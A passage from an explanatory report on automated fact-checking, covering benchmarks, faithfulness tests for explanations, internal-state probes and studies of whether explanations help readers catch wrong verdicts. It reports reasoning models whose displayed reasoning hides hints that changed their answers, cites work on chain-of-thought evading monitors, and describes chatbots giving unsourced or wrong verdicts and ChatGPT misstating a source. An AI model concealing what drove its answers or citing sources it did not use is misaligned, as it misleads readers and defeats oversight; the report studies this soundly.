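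Models can also give different verdicts on the same claim. AlDahoul and Zaki happened to submit the true-or-false questions to the Claude models twice, and the two runs matched on 96% to 97% of verdicts. At that rate, a service publishing 1,000 verdicts a day would change 30 to 40 of them if it ran the same claims again. If a claim is simply true or false, at least one of two differing verdicts must be wrong, and a reader who repeated the check might get a different verdict from the published one.

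### Benchmarks that also score the evidence

A correct verdict with bad evidence doesn't satisfy the replication rule, and some benchmarks take this into account. The best known is AVeriTeC, which *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes as 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Systems must label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The first AVeriTeC competition counted a claim as correctly checked only if the verdict was right and the retrieved evidence was good enough (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*).

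This makes scores look low. The winner of the next competition scored 33.17%, according to *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025), but that doesn't mean two-thirds of its verdicts were wrong. When *ClaimCheck* compared systems by their verdicts alone, on a different part of the dataset, the best two were right 72.4% and 75.2% of the time, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both now old models. The 2025 competition allowed only openly available models that could run on a single graphics card and answer within a minute, so it tested systems a small newsroom could afford to run and excluded the most capable ones.

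Scores from the two competitions aren't comparable either, because the organisers replaced the measure of evidence quality with one based on a language model (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the winning team, lists results on the same test under both scoring methods. The winner scored 0.33 under the new method and another entry scored 0.20, but under the old method the winner scored 0.41 and the other entry 0.49. Which system counts as more accurate therefore depends heavily on how the test judges evidence.

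*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two datasets of claims about Wikipedia. The system searched small collections containing the evidence that human annotators had used. A single search found a complete set of that evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so almost every mistake happened after retrieval. Even so, the system was right on only 65.0% of the AVeriTeC claims.

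Some of these mistakes came from the system's own safeguards. After the model gave a verdict, a set of rules changed it to "not enough information" if the model's assessment of the evidence did not support it. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six points. One of the Wikipedia claims was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and its reasoning concluded that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the mismatch but changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A person reading the reasoning could have corrected the verdict in seconds, but so could a rule that compared it with the written conclusion.

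When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small collections with full ones, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending on the dataset. Letting the model plan more searches didn't recover the loss. A larger model would probably be better at both finding evidence and judging claims, but a system tested with the evidence supplied can be expected to score lower when it has to find that evidence itself.

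Fact-checking competitions are also starting to test more than verdicts. In one task at CheckThat! 2026, part of a long-running series, systems must generate a whole fact-checking article. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) explains that the training data include the source documents that professionals consulted. A whole article is closer to what a service would publish, but its score doesn't directly measure how often the verdict is right.

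### Which claims automated verdicts get right

Automated verdicts are most accurate when the system is given enough evidence to settle the claim. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against supplied evidence. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added to the models it combined, it scored 96.2 out of 100 on the development data, and it came first or joint first in all four categories of the official test. The system used the pairing of test claims as a clue, which is not available for claims in circulation. Still, the result shows that 2026 models can read evidence very accurately when someone has already found it.

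*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for checking statistical claims in articles against the data behind them. One of its tools, Auto Check, uses GPT-4.1 to write and run code on the data, then gives a verdict. To test the extension, the researchers wrote an article about the film industry based on a dataset of 1,724 films. It included six claims whose correct verdicts they had decided in advance. Three were accurate, two were misleading and one couldn't be settled from the data. Twenty-two people then checked the article with Auto Check, a chatbot, a table viewer and a chart builder. In 79 cases, the researchers could compare Auto Check's verdict and the participant's verdict with the correct one.

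| Correct verdict | Verdicts compared | Auto Check right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the mistakes on misleading claims concerned a single sentence. It combined a correct fact, that dramas had the highest average rating on the film site IMDb, with the conclusion that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. Code can confirm the average, but the average doesn't support the conclusion. Political claims often mislead in the same way. The minister's unemployment figures could be right even if he was wrong to suggest that the government caused the fall.

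Participants did only slightly better than Auto Check on misleading claims, which does little to show that people are good at spotting them. Participants could also see Auto Check's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The 79 verdicts cover only six claims, and GPT-4.1 is an older model. Professional fact checkers or a current model might have done much better.

Auto Check always labelled the unverifiable claim verified or misleading, never undecidable from the data. Systems in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition had similar trouble. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, none scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Those systems used small models, but the difficulty matters for any service that plans to withhold a verdict when its evidence is inadequate.

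When a claim is new, a model has no earlier fact checks to rely on. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-32B on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, and each model called most of them incorrect. This is mildly encouraging, but ten claims is a very small sample, and a model that called claims false too readily would also have done well.

Some of the clearest failures involve images and breaking news. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before it published its own articles on them, so the chatbots couldn't copy its verdicts. Some chatbots wrongly said that pictures and footage came from Iran or Israel, that AI-generated political banners were real, or that a fake council poster was official. These examples show the kinds of mistakes chatbots make on new material, but not how often they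 make them. Researchers have started to build tests for claims that involve images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) uses 1,297 claims that combine text with an image, all from real fact-checking articles.

During wars, false footage spreads before anyone has investigated it. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the June 2025 conflict. In March 2026, RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* described similar errors about a new war.

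ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material about that war, but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact checkers, including Factnameh. Factnameh is the only Persian-language signatory to the fact checkers' code, and it published 92 fact checks and investigations between 28 February and 8 April.

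## Whether explanations report how the verdict was reached

When an automated verdict is wrong, the published explanation should help someone find out why. It can do that only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports how the system reached the verdict, but many systems choose a verdict first and write the reasons afterwards. A language model can justify either label for the minister's claim equally well, citing the falling unemployment rate for "true" or the rising number of unemployed people for "false", but neither justification would show what led to the label.

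A fact checker also writes her article after reaching a verdict, but she can usually remember which document convinced her. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and the real cause of its label may not be the most likely text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable people find it.

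Unfaithful explanations do more damage when nobody approves the verdicts before publication. Suppose a system has learned to label every claim from a government account as true, and 90 of 100 such claims are true. It gets the other ten wrong and publishes a different, convincing explanation with each. An editor might catch some of the ten by checking the sources, even if the explanations misled her about why the system erred. Without an editor, auditors and complainants would find what looked like ten unrelated mistakes. They could correct all ten without fixing the system, which would then mislabel the next false claim from a government account.

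### Taking the evidence away

Researchers can test an explanation by changing what the system reads. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, set out two measures that have become standard. Let *x* be everything the system reads, *r* the passage it cites, and *p(v | x)* the probability it gives to its verdict *v*. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the researchers remove the cited passage:

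comprehensiveness = p(v | x) − p(v | x without r)

Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only the cited passage:

sufficiency = p(v | x) − p(v | r)

If the passage produced the verdict, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose a system labels the minister's claim true with a probability of 0.90 and cites the statistical office's table. Without the table, the probability falls to 0.85. Comprehensiveness is that drop of 0.05, so the table apparently contributed little to the verdict.

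Another possible reason for the small fall is that the system also read a news article that gives the same figures, so it could do without either source but not both. These two invented systems show that sufficiency doesn't establish whether an explanation reports how the verdict was reached.

| What the system reads with the claim | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
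| Everything except the cited table | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only the cited table | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| No evidence | 0.84 | 0.35 |

Both systems have a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.02. But System A would have called the claim true without any evidence, perhaps because of the claim's wording or something in the training data, while System B needed the evidence and had two copies of it. A careful test therefore also includes removing all the evidence, and removing together any passages that repeat each other.

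Readers can rarely run these tests, because they see one answer and no probabilities. An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the verdicts. But with 100 runs of each version, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine percentage points, and detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 would take roughly 1,000 runs of each. The publisher of a fully automated service could test a sample of claims much more easily.

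### Highlighted words

Some systems explain a verdict by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Some methods find these words by deleting or masking each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes. Others use the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, or its attention weights, which govern how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. Sun points out that highlighting single words can't show how parts of the text work together. If a name in the claim matches a name in the evidence, highlighting both doesn't show that the match mattered, so newer methods highlight pairs of words or phrases.

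A method that chooses words by deleting them has an advantage in a comprehensiveness test, because the test also deletes text. Many evaluations avoid this problem by comparing the highlights with words that people consider important. But that measures plausibility, and a system could highlight exactly the words a person would choose and still have relied on something else. For example, *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) compared highlights from two attention-based systems with human choices for 300 claims. Even with the cut-off that gave the best match on each claim, the better system scored 87.6 out of 100 for overlap.

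Highlights can also explain the wrong part of a system. *Improving Explainable Fact-Checking via Sentence-Level Factual Reasoning* (Vargas, Salles and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for Portuguese news in which one model judges whether a sentence is impartial, and ChatGPT then judges whether it is true. Two common highlighting methods, LIME and SHAP, mark the words behind the first judgement only. ChatGPT explains the second in a paragraph it writes itself. A reader who sees coloured words beside a "fake" label could easily assume that they explain the label.

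### Written reasons and the CLUE method

Researchers can test whether a written explanation is faithful by changing the claim or the evidence and seeing whether the explanation changes to match. They can't delete the explanation from the system's input, because the system produces it as output. If they add a word that strongly affects the verdict, a faithful explanation should tend to mention that word, but it can leave out a word that has no effect.

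Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, used this test on explanations of why a model was unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one verdict has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly:

u = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers the three possible verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs, measured how much each one changed the entropy, and recorded whether the explanation mentioned it. Their score is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the word was mentioned. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means that explanations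 mention influential words no more often than irrelevant ones.

When the researchers simply prompted a model to explain its uncertainty, all the scores were negative, ranging from −0.028 to −0.130 across three models and two sets of claims. The explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. This is poor evidence of faithfulness, although it comes from 2024 models with only 9 to 14 billion parameters.

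Sun and colleagues then tried to do better with a method called CLUE, which finds the likely sources of uncertainty before the model writes about them. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the entropy of the model's verdict.
2. Use the model's attention weights to find pairs of phrases, in the claim and the evidence or in two pieces of evidence, that seem to have influenced the verdict.
3. Have a language model label each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
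4. Give the three most important pairs to the original model and ask it to explain how they affect its certainty.

For the minister's claim, CLUE might pair "the rate fell to 6.1%" in one document with "647,000 people are out of work, up from 640,000" in another. The explanation would present the conflict between the two as the reason for the model's uncertainty. That would be more useful to a fact checker than a certainty score of 65% alone, the kind of figure the Polish director found hard to interpret.

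CLUE's scores were all positive, but the highest was only 0.102, from a version that also steered the model's attention towards the chosen phrases as it wrote. A correlation of that size means that whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in how much the word mattered. CLUE is clearly better than plain prompting, but its explanations are far from reliable reports of why a model is unsure. They also covered at most 44% of the phrase pairs the method supplied, and at least 20% of the pairs they mentioned came from elsewhere.

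The test is rough, since an explanation may repeat an inserted adjective only because it quotes the phrase around it. CLUE deals only with conflicts and agreements in the evidence, so it can't explain doubt caused by a missing document. It also needs the model's probabilities and attention weights, which outsiders can't get from most commercial systems.

Human raters in the same study preferred CLUE's explanations to the plain ones, but for overall quality they slightly preferred the less faithful of CLUE's two versions. So people's preferences are an unsafe guide to which explanations a publisher should use. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) later tested how readers use such explanations, but first lightly edited the text, partly to add phrases or certainty figures that the model had left out.

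### Citations

Readers can open a cited source, but automated fact checks often don't cite one. Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to verify something, using phrases such as "is this true", and recovered Grok's answers to about 30,000 of them.

| What Grok's answer gave as its source | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A link or a named outlet, fact checker, document or institution | 30.4% |
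| Unnamed reports or searches | 59.8% |
| No evidence | 9.8% |

At most three answers in ten could therefore satisfy the fact checkers' replication rule, and probably fewer did, since a newspaper's name alone doesn't lead readers to the right article. Grok may have found good sources for some of the other answers, but readers couldn't tell from the reply. In many cases, the reply was the only check on the post. Of the 29,294 posts that people had questioned, only 3.3% carried a visible Community Note.

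The percentages come from another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sorted the answers into the three categories. The human check that Wack and Warren report covered verdicts but not sources. Large errors seem unlikely, because naming a source is fairly easy to distinguish from mentioning "reports", but the percentages may not be accurate to the decimal places given.

A named source may not support the sentence it accompanies. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on answers to medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Even when GPT-4o searched the web, the sources it gave did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may do much better. A publisher could also catch many of these errors without an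 editor by using software to compare each sentence with the page it cites.

That comparison wouldn't show whether the system had used the page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) separates citations that support a statement from citations that influenced it. A model may answer from what it learned in training, then attach a retrieved page that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, as many as 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. The distinction also applies to a fact-checking service, but the experiment was too limited in scope for the percentage to apply there.

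For someone reading a single verdict, a page that supports it may be good enough, even if the system didn't use that page to reach it. But on the next claim, the system may rely on outdated memory and cite an old page that agrees. An auditor who had checked only whether citations supported the text would have had no warning of this error.

### Displayed reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some services show these steps to users. Because the steps come before the verdict, they could be a record of how the model reached it, but they could also be a justification for an answer the model was going to give anyway.

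In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning a model displays mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the models gave reasons for the answer without mentioning the hint.

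An automated fact checker could receive similar hints. A user might write "this is obviously fake, right?", or the owner might add an instruction to treat one party's claims with suspicion. If such a hint changed the verdict, the displayed reasoning might still discuss only the evidence. Publishing the reasoning would then do little to protect against the political interference that opponents of full automation fear. Publishing the instructions and testing whether verdicts change without them would be more informative.

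Hints are a hard test of displayed reasoning, because a model can follow one without intermediate steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that the written steps were much more revealing when the model could not do the task without them. In fact checking, a long calculation from several tables might be such a task, but judging a claim that the model already leans towards accepting would not be.

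Even when a model's reasoning reaches the right conclusion, it may not determine the verdict. In the case of the claim about Labor Day, a model reasoned that the claim was false but marked it "supported". Reasoning that matches the verdict but didn't produce it is harder to catch than such a mismatch, and researchers still disagree about how to measure the faithfulness of displayed reasoning. Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing whether the existing measures are reliable. A publisher who reports a good score on one measure would therefore need to explain what it measures.

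### A verdict computed from its explanation

ProoFVer avoids the problem by generating the explanation first and computing the verdict from it. The system uses natural logic, a way of reasoning directly with phrases in ordinary language. A language model goes through the claim from left to right, pairs each phrase with a phrase from the evidence, and labels how the two are related, for example whether they mean the same thing, one follows from the other, they contradict each other, or they are unrelated.

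A simple program then reads the labels in order. The verdict starts as "supported", and each label either leaves it unchanged or changes it according to a fixed table. The program isn't given the claim or the evidence, so only the labels can affect the verdict. These three examples from Krishna and colleagues show how it works.

| Claim | Deciding step in the proof | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The grave digger chose *No Country for Old Men* as the best of 2007 | "The grave digger" contradicts "National Board of Review" | Refuted |
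| Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors a year | "Feeds" is unrelated to "attracting" | Not enough information |
| Southampton F.C. is a soccer team | "Is a soccer team" follows from "is a professional association football club" | Supported |

ProoFVer didn't lose accuracy by working this way. Its best version gave the right label for 79.5% of test claims in FEVER, a large collection of claims based on Wikipedia, which was the highest label accuracy in the public ranking at the time. Krishna and colleagues also tested it on a dataset designed to catch systems that judge a claim by its wording and ignore the evidence. ProoFVer was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the next best system. The other systems nearly caught up after further training on similar examples, so requiring a proof isn't the only way to make a system use the evidence.

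The proofs also make mistakes easier to trace. When ProoFVer checked a claim that the song "Hot Right Now" was mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, it paired "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by" and labelled the first as following from the second. It then judged the claim to be supported, although the evidence showed that the song was his. A reader of the proof can see that the system ignored "mistakenly". A publisher could search all earlier proofs for the same error, or find every verdict that relied on a sentence that has since changed.

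This faithfulness is limited because a neural network writes the proof that determines the verdict, and nothing explains why the network labelled two phrases as contradictory. The proof also doesn't explain why the search returned some sentences and missed others. When 15 people tried to predict ProoFVer's verdicts, they succeeded 81.7% of the time with the proofs and 69.4% with the evidence alone. The researchers hadn't given them the rules for turning labels into verdicts, which would have let them look up the answers.

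ProoFVer also handles only a narrow range of claims. It concluded that the television series *Psych* was "neither a drama nor comedy", despite evidence that it was both, because the two negative words cancelled out. It failed to refute a claim that North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940 because it compared the years one by one and could not represent a period. It would also have trouble with the minister's claim, since checking it from the official table requires comparing 6.4% with 6.1%, and natural logic has no arithmetic. ProoFVer would do better if it found a sentence stating that the rate had fallen, but then it would depend on someone else's comparison.

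Later systems have kept the basic design and applied it more widely. *QA-NatVer* (2023) chooses the label for each pair of phrases by having a model answer questions about them. Kekatos and colleagues list versions that work with tables or use large language models without special training. Other proof systems translate claims into formal languages that can express arithmetic, but a translation error can produce a valid proof about a different claim. Claims are easiest to prove faithfully when they are short, literal and close in wording to the evidence, whereas many political claims mislead by what they imply.

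### Reading a model's internal states

Another approach is to examine the model's internal workings instead of its explanations. As a language model processes a sentence, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many sentences known to be true or false, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as "true". If a fact checker returned "true" but the probe's total was low, the publisher could withhold the verdict.

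Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained probes on simple statements about several subjects, such as cities, animals and inventions, and tested them on a subject left out of the training. The probes were right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model. This is well above guessing, so the activations contain something related to truth, but the probes were less accurate than many of the verdicts such probes would check.

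In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found a more basic weakness. Probes that worked on plain statements often failed when the researchers added "not". A probe that recognises "Paris is in France" as true should recognise "Paris is not in France" as false. If it can't, it has probably learned to detect something that happened to accompany truth in its training examples. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) solved much of this problem by training on both plain and negated statements, and reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

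In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to detect wrong answers. The probes worked well on questions like those in training but often failed on other datasets. The researchers concluded that models represent truthfulness in several ways, each tied to particular skills, with no signal common to all. The models they tested are now old, but a service that checks whatever claims are circulating would still have to test its probe on new claims about unfamiliar topics before relying on it.

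A probe reads the same model that gave the verdict, so it also lacks the independence of a second fact checker. If the model learned a false belief in training, its activations may represent that belief as true, and the probe would then agree with the wrong verdict. A probe could be more useful for catching a model whose output differs from what it represents internally, for instance because of an instruction from its owner.

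## Whether explanations help people catch wrong verdicts

The argument that open inspection can replace an editor's approval depends on readers noticing when a published verdict is wrong. A faithful explanation gives them a chance to notice, but they still have to read it, doubt it and compare it with the evidence. If explanations mostly persuade people that verdicts are right, removing the editor would leave more mistakes uncorrected and make readers more confident in them.

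### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a dataset of statements that people had written, using Wikipedia, to fool others. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group saw only the claims, and the other four also saw, respectively, Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT, both of these, and ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. Each group had 16 people. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right answer in 78% of its explanations.

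On average, people who read explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim. People who read passages did about as well (73%), but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read explanations. The results differed greatly depending on whether ChatGPT's explanation gave the right answer.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
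|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw no explanation. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests they rarely noticed a problem. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject.

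These readers also did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone would have done (74% against 78%). They corrected 35% of its wrong answers but overturned 13% of its right ones. By the break-even condition, they would therefore have improved the results only if ChatGPT had been wrong more than 27% of the time. The groups had only 16 people each and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. An editor who approves a draft after reading only its explanation is in much the same position as these readers.

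### Evidence one click away

Warren and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Show me the evidence*, an experiment that put the evidence beside the verdict. They recruited 208 native English speakers online and showed each one eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Every claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty above 50%. The verdicts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model that the researchers chose partly because it provided the probabilities needed to calculate certainty.

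Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. A verdict explanation described how the evidence supported the verdict. An uncertainty explanation, produced with the CLUE method, described what made the model more or less certain. The third kind only repeated the verdict and the percentage in a sentence. The uncertainty explanations could be confusing. For a claim that windmills never generate as much energy as it takes to build them, one explanation cited a headline debunking the claim, but also treated part of that headline as support for the claim because that part repeated the claim's words.

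For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. In early trials, the researchers had asked whether the claim was true, but people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The new question made the task more like an editor's decision about whether to publish a draft.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
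|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Made the appropriate choice | 69.6% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The third row averages how often people used right predictions and how often they declined wrong ones. By this measure, the groups were almost equally accurate. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used either right or wrong predictions. The verdict group used wrong predictions four percentage points more often than the group without explanations. That difference could be chance, but the researchers had planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a small one.

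Across all three groups, participants declined 64% of the wrong predictions and 27% of the right ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people rejected 35% of wrong explanations, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 64%, because someone can ask for more research without having found a mistake. At those rates, participants reviewing 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 were wrong, would stop about 64 wrong verdicts and 239 right ones. They might be less suspicious of a service that was usually right than of one that was wrong half the time.

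Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with helping participants judge the AI. Participants said they used it in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. However, every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it. The experiment does suggest that explanations do little harm when people can also see the evidence.

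Explanations also led people to look at less evidence. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Readers may save time this way without losing accuracy, as participants did here. But it weakens the inspection argument, which depends on people checking the evidence as well as the explanation.

The certainty percentage had a clearer effect. Participants used 63% of the predictions with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. That would help if the percentages were well calibrated, but it also makes people more likely to accept a wrong prediction shown with high certainty. Participants' own confidence was little help in spotting errors, averaging about 5.8 on a seven-point scale when the AI was right and 5.7 when it was wrong.

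### How often people open sources

Two-thirds of the participants in that experiment opened every document, but people seem much less willing to follow links to other websites. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which Warren and colleagues cite, reports a question-answering experiment in which participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time.

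In the original experiment, participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI assistant. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links, and each participant saw all eight combinations. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, and asked participants not to search the web themselves. When an answer had links, the researchers recorded whether the participant clicked any.

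The 22–28% therefore measures single clicks, which don't show that people read or understood the page. It also comes from people whose task was to find the right answer. People scrolling through social media might click less often, and those with a stake in a disputed claim might click more. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, also cited by Warren and colleagues, only about 7% clicked, even though the questions were about health.

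Participants relied less on wrong answers when Theta listed sources, even though they seldom opened the links. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' apparent credibility may have mattered more than their contents. The researchers had vetted the links, so the result is only weak evidence that citations help in general. A careless service could put a respectable link beside a wrong verdict, and most readers would never find out that the page didn't support it.

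Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants accepted nine of those answers. They were slightly more confident in these than in the right answers they accepted (6.15 out of 7, against 5.97). Participants then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, but changed their answers in only three cases. Over both rounds, they overcame a wrong answer 11 times, seven of them after checking sources. In four other cases they checked sources and still accepted the wrong answer. There are too few cases to give reliable rates, but checking sources seems to help without being enough on its own.

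### What gives a wrong explanation away

Wrong explanations sometimes contain contradictions that help people catch them. When participants in the study by Si and colleagues rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that supported it. Similarly, Kim and colleagues watched one participant notice that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, ask three more rounds of questions, and reach the right answer.

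Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which makes their explanations better but could make the remaining mistakes harder to spot. If a system misreads an unemployment table and then reasons correctly from the wrong figure, nothing in the explanation reveals the error, so the reader has to check the table itself. In the group that saw both explanations and passages, 63.5% of the successful rejections relied on the passages and only 15.9% on contradictions.

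Someone could also write an explanation to mislead. The experiment by Si and colleagues came close to this by having ChatGPT argue both for and against a claim, so that one argument was always for the wrong answer. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. Wikipedia ranked him fifth, but ChatGPT wrote in its argument for the claim that Wikipedia ranked him third, and some participants believed it.

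Seeing arguments for both sides helped people catch ChatGPT's ordinary mistakes, raising their accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%. But it lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims that ChatGPT's single explanation had got right, because they now also saw an argument for the false side. In several cases ChatGPT refused to argue for the wrong side, which revealed the answer. A propagandist could pick the most persuasive of many drafts and leave out the opposing argument, so this experiment probably understates the danger.

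Warren and colleagues also warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive. Their participants often noticed when an explanation didn't match its documents, but this would be harder with longer or more complex ones.

### Approval ratings and performance

Journalists might be better than crowdworkers at spotting such problems. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested both groups in *Beyond Transparency: Evaluating Explainability in AI-Supported Fact-Checking*, analysing responses from 406 people who used one of three versions of a news-checking dashboard. All versions showed an article, its source and an AI rating of its truthfulness. The second added a readability score and highlighted emotional language and claims worth checking, and the third added a written explanation.

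Participants found the dashboard significantly more useful and easier to understand with either kind of explanation, but their accuracy did not consistently improve. With written explanations, both journalists and crowdworkers had higher median accuracy, but results varied more from person to person. The explanations drew on work by human fact checkers at Snopes and stood in for the output of an ideal system. Since even these did not consistently improve accuracy, a publisher shouldn't assume that fluent machine-written ones will.

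The experiment provides less evidence about how experts differ from other readers. According to *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, a related 2024 study had over 400 crowdworkers but only 27 journalists. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues cite that study as evidence that explanations increase trust in AI output even when it is wrong, especially among lay users. This gives some support to leaving the decision with professionals, but a sample of 27 journalists is too small to establish how well the profession would do.

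A larger group of journalists gave an automated system very good reviews. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, built a system that uses language models to split a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five based on the assumption that the claim is true and five on the assumption that it is false. The system searches the web for answers, counts how many support or contradict the claim, chooses a rating and writes an article explaining it. The researchers recruited 103 professional journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience, and showed them how the process worked and what it had produced for five claims.

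Of these journalists, 93% rated the process's trustworthiness as adequate or better, and 90.3% rated its transparency the same way. In 60% of the comparisons, they judged the system's summary more credible and rigorous than one by a human fact checker, and in another 21.2% they judged the two equal. But they found the system's summaries factually aligned with the human ones in only 67% of ratings. So some journalists apparently preferred summaries that disagreed with the human fact checker's.

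Altoe and colleagues did not ask the journalists to find wrong verdicts, although some of the system's verdicts were wrong. The final version scored 70% on claims from three fact-checking organisations, after the researchers removed claims about images and claims that nobody could verify. They also counted a rating as correct if it was one step away on the scale, so about three in ten ratings were at least two steps out. A journalist could find the system clear and trustworthy without being able to tell which ratings were wrong.

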